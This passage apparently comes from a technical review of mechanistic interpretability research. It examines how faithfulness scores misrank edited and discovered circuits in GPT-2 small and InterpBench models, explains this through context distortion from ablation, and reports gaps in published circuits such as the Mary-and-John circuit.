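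Comparing circuits more coarsely can therefore hide differences that matter along with those that don't. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP layers agreed well between examples, but nearly as well between unrelated tasks. In the copying experiment, keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen edges, raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 points in the largest model, which made an incomplete circuit look almost complete. Sheng and Fu's Lean results also changed with the kind of circuit and the level of comparison.

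*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* shows that if researchers may choose any level of description at which two explanations match, then any two networks with the same outputs count as having the same explanation. Researchers therefore have to fix the level before comparing explanations. For XOR, "computes OR and NAND" and "looks for one input without the other" are the same explanation if the level includes only the output, but different explanations if it also includes intermediate values.

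Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction or control. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities, without having to decide which is true. But even if one circuit is enough to predict what a model will do, someone who wants to remove a behaviour has to disable every circuit that can produce it.

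## Edited reference circuits: when the score prefers the worse circuit

When several circuits for a task pass the same tests, researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness. This makes sense only if better circuits score higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests that assumption without relying on a discovery method. It takes known circuits, swaps some of their components for others, and checks whether ranking the edited circuits by faithfulness gives the same order as ranking them by agreement with the whole model.

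### Swapping components at constant size

Ten of the reference circuits came from InterpBench, whose models are trained to contain an intended circuit. Researchers had found the other four in language models. Three are in GPT-2 small. One supplies the name "Mary", one completes a range of years with a later year (Greater-Than), and one spells out an acronym. The fourth, Docstring, is in a small transformer without MLP layers and fills in variable names in Python documentation.

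To edit a circuit, the researchers removed some of its components at random and added the same number from outside it. They swapped either a single component or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, and produced up to 30 versions at each level. They kept every version, however badly it worked. Since the circuit's size never changed, it can't explain any difference in the scores.

They measured two things for each circuit:

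- **F**, the faithfulness score, is minus the average KL divergence between the whole model's output probabilities and the circuit's, on 100 prompts. The best possible value is 0.
- **Q**, the agreement, is the share of answers that match the whole model's on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, Q is the share of answers that give a later year.)

They measured F under resample, mean and zero ablation, but always used resample ablation for Q. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W if

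Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For example, suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 40% on every prompt. Circuit B gives "Mary" 95%, so it always agrees with the model. Circuit W gives "Mary" 45%, so it always answers "John". W has the better faithfulness score (F is −0.05 for W and −0.56 for B) because its probabilities are closer to the model's, even though it never gives the model's preferred answer.

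KL divergence compares all the probabilities, while agreement depends only on the top answer, so we should expect some misranking even if both measurements work properly.

### How often the order is wrong

The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two edited versions of the same circuit. The figures in brackets are the average loss of agreement, in percentage points, from following the score in those cases.

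| Task | F under resample ablation | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 0.7% to 16.3% | 1.1% to 21.6% | 8.4% to 70.2% |

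Random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs. Under zero ablation, faithfulness did worse than that on Greater-Than and on two InterpBench tasks, where it misranked about 70% of pairs.

The resample ablation column is the fairest test because F and Q use the same kind of ablation there. The other columns partly measure a mismatch between ablations, like the one Miller and colleagues found in Tracr models. The high rates still matter in practice because researchers compare circuits that were found and tested with different ablations.

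With matching ablations, most errors were small. The researchers counted a pair as misranked however small the difference in agreement. They ran each of the 100 test prompts with replacement activations from three other prompts, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, a single answer changes Q by a third of a point. On the four pretrained-model tasks, the median loss among misranked pairs was 1 point, or about three answers out of 300. Only 0.7% of the pairs on these tasks (333 of 50,535) were misranked with a loss of 5 points or more, and the proportion on InterpBench was about the same.

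The overall rates also depend on which circuits are compared. Many pairs are easy to rank because one circuit is missing a single component and the other is missing three-quarters of them. Among versions of the Mary-and-John circuit with only one edge swapped, ranking by faithfulness got 26% of pairs wrong, compared with 6.1% overall. But these versions agreed with the model 99% of the time on average, so choosing the wrong one would usually make little difference.

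Using a different score did not solve the problem. Across all 14 tasks, the misranking rate under resample ablation was 3.7% for KL divergence, 6.1% for a score based on logits and 5.2% for one based on the probabilities of right and wrong answers.

### Broken circuits that outscore the built-in one

The most extreme case is the InterpBench model for task 93. Its built-in circuit has 111 edges and agreed with the model on 99.9% of answers. The researchers made 30 versions of the circuit with 83 of the edges swapped, and these agreed with the model on only 10.8% of answers on average. Under zero ablation, all 30 got a higher faithfulness score than the built-in circuit.

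The built-in circuit probably fails under zero ablation because it relies on constant outputs from spare components, which InterpBench's training allows. The score gaps suggest that the failure can be severe. In a quarter of the cases where an edited circuit beat an InterpBench reference under zero ablation, the KL divergences differed by 48 or more. A gap that large is only possible if the reference gives some of the model's answers almost zero probability. KL divergence penalises such confident mistakes far more than uncertainty, so a broken circuit that gives every answer a similar probability can score better.

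Under resample ablation, the built-in circuits did much better. In only 50 of 1,769 comparisons, an edited version outscored an InterpBench reference that agreed better with the model, and the loss was always under 5 points. The score was therefore a reliable guide to the intended circuit when the ablation matched the one used to train the models.

Faithfulness was less reliable for the published Mary and John circuit under mean ablation. Swapping 48 of the circuit's 963 edges lowered average agreement from 99.0% to 94.7%, but faithfulness wrongly ranked the edited version higher in 25 of 30 comparisons.

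### Choosing among discovered circuits

Random edits are not what researchers normally have to choose between, so the paper also compared circuits from four discovery methods. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task and cut the results to the size of the reference circuit. They then compared circuits from the same method. On the four pretrained-model tasks under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked these shares of pairs:

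| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% | 2.0 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 |

These rates are higher than for the edited circuits, probably because repeated runs of one method tend to produce circuits of similar quality. The losses were correspondingly small. Of the 959 misranked pairs, only 36 had a loss of 5 points or more, and on InterpBench only two of 1,310 did. Choosing by faithfulness therefore often misses the best of several good circuits, but under matching ablations it rarely leads to a bad one.

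Q is also limited, because closer agreement with the model doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit is closer to the true mechanism. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model at least as often, on average, as the circuit the model was trained to contain.

A more likely explanation is that the references include edges they don't need. To run an InterpBench circuit in a test that ablates edges, the researchers had to keep every outgoing edge of each component in it. For one task, this raised the number of edges from 30 to 587. EAP-IG could choose any 587 edges, so it could pick more useful ones. A "worse" circuit in this experiment is therefore one that reproduces the model's answers less well, and the paper acknowledges that such a circuit isn't necessarily further from the model's actual computation.

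### Components with altered inputs

The paper attributes misranking to what it calls context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they run under abnormal conditions.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit fires when its total input exceeds 5. The rest of the circuit supplies 4, and a component outside the circuit always supplies 2. In the whole model the total is 6, so the neuron fires. Zero ablation removes the outside input, which leaves 4, so the neuron doesn't fire. A second circuit might avoid this neuron and use a less accurate route that needs no outside input. It would score higher because the ablation affects it less, even if the first circuit performs more of the model's computation.

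To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits. They chose a random set of components and, in both circuits of each pair, gave those components' ablated incoming edges the values they have when the whole model runs on the same prompt. They left everything else ablated and recalculated F. If altered inputs had caused the misranking, restoring the right ones should put the better circuit first.

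They tried ten sets of components at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%. A repair counted only if the same set corrected the order on both the original and the unseen prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. Restoring 80% of the components repaired 92 pairs, and restoring 5% repaired 60. The typical successful repair at 5% restored the inputs of one component.

This shows that the ranking can depend on a few of the replaced inputs. It is weaker evidence that those inputs caused the mistake, because up to 50 restorations were tried for each pair. If a random restoration had a 10% chance of reversing any ranking, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. The actual attempts were not independent, because the smaller sets were usually drawn from a larger one that had worked. Confirming the repair on new prompts rules out the possibility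 that it worked only on the first prompts, but doesn't correct for the number of restorations tried.

Applying the same restorations to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would settle the question, but the researchers did not run this control. If the order reversed just as often for those pairs, restoring inputs would only be reshuffling the scores.

The way the researchers selected the pairs also limits what the 96% figure means. They included only pairs that differed in agreement by at least 0.5 points and were misranked on both sets of prompts, and they spread the pairs over tasks, methods and types of ablation. The figure therefore describes persistent errors, and many of the other misrankings may be due to small differences and chance.

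The 50 pairs misranked under resample ablation have a deeper problem. Q is also measured with everything outside the circuit resampled, so altered inputs affect it too. A circuit with a higher Q performs better under one kind of replacement, but nobody knows which circuit would perform better with its normal inputs. No test can avoid this problem completely, because leaving everything outside the circuit intact means running the whole model.

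### High scores with different heads

When a faithfulness score can't identify the right circuit, another check is to compare the circuit's components with a reference. Seth and colleagues used both checks on six methods for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path along which it averages gradients. IBCircuit learns a mask. CD-T separates the part of each activation that is relevant to the answer from the rest, then follows that part through the network.

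| Method | Faithfulness, resample ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Published heads among its top 15 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 |

Three methods scored perfectly under resample ablation, although their top components included only 60 to 67% of the published heads. Which method is best also depends on the measure. EAP-GP found the most published heads but had the second-lowest score under zero ablation, while CD-T had the highest score and found none.

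The columns probably describe different sets of components, so they aren't strong evidence that very different circuits can be equally faithful. The overlap covers only the top 15, while the faithfulness scores are for much larger circuits. In another experiment with the same sparsity setting, the circuits kept 70% of all heads and MLP layers, which would be about 109 of 156 in GPT-2 small. A circuit of that size could contain every published head even if six of them ranked below the top 15.

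CD-T's zero is also less surprising because twelve of its top 15 components are MLP layers. The reference contains only attention heads, so at most three could have matched. The published circuit was tested with all the MLP layers left running, so its lack of MLP layers reflects the study's setup and doesn't show that the model can do without them.

Seth and colleagues point out that ACDC's low scores are partly due to how they compared the methods. ACDC finds a set of edges that can be any size, and they had to convert this into a fixed number of components. They also ran each method with only one random seed.

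### What people left out of their circuits

The published circuits are hypotheses that passed particular tests. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of ablation choices. The original test of the Docstring circuit, for example, copied the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run, which lets information reach the answer through components outside the circuit. When the misranking experiments resampled everything outside the same circuit, it agreed with the model on only 34% of answers. Three of the four discovery methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average.

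The Mary-and-John circuit agreed with GPT-2 small 99% of the time in the same experiments, but it failed to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked separately at the prompts on which the model chooses the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the published circuit of 26 heads gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model gets fewer than 1% of prompts wrong, so a circuit could reproduce none of its mistakes and still agree with it 99% of the time.

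Zhang and colleagues then searched outside the circuit for heads that would reproduce the mistakes. They added 63, counting a head once for each sentence position where it was restored. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The search was designed to reproduce mistakes, so some improvement was likely, but circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes.

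Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. For example, when a sentence said that somebody "gave a bone to" somebody, the researchers replaced what these heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Such replacements restored the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced. GPT-2's choice of name therefore sometimes depends on the object, and the published circuit leaves out heads that carry this influence.
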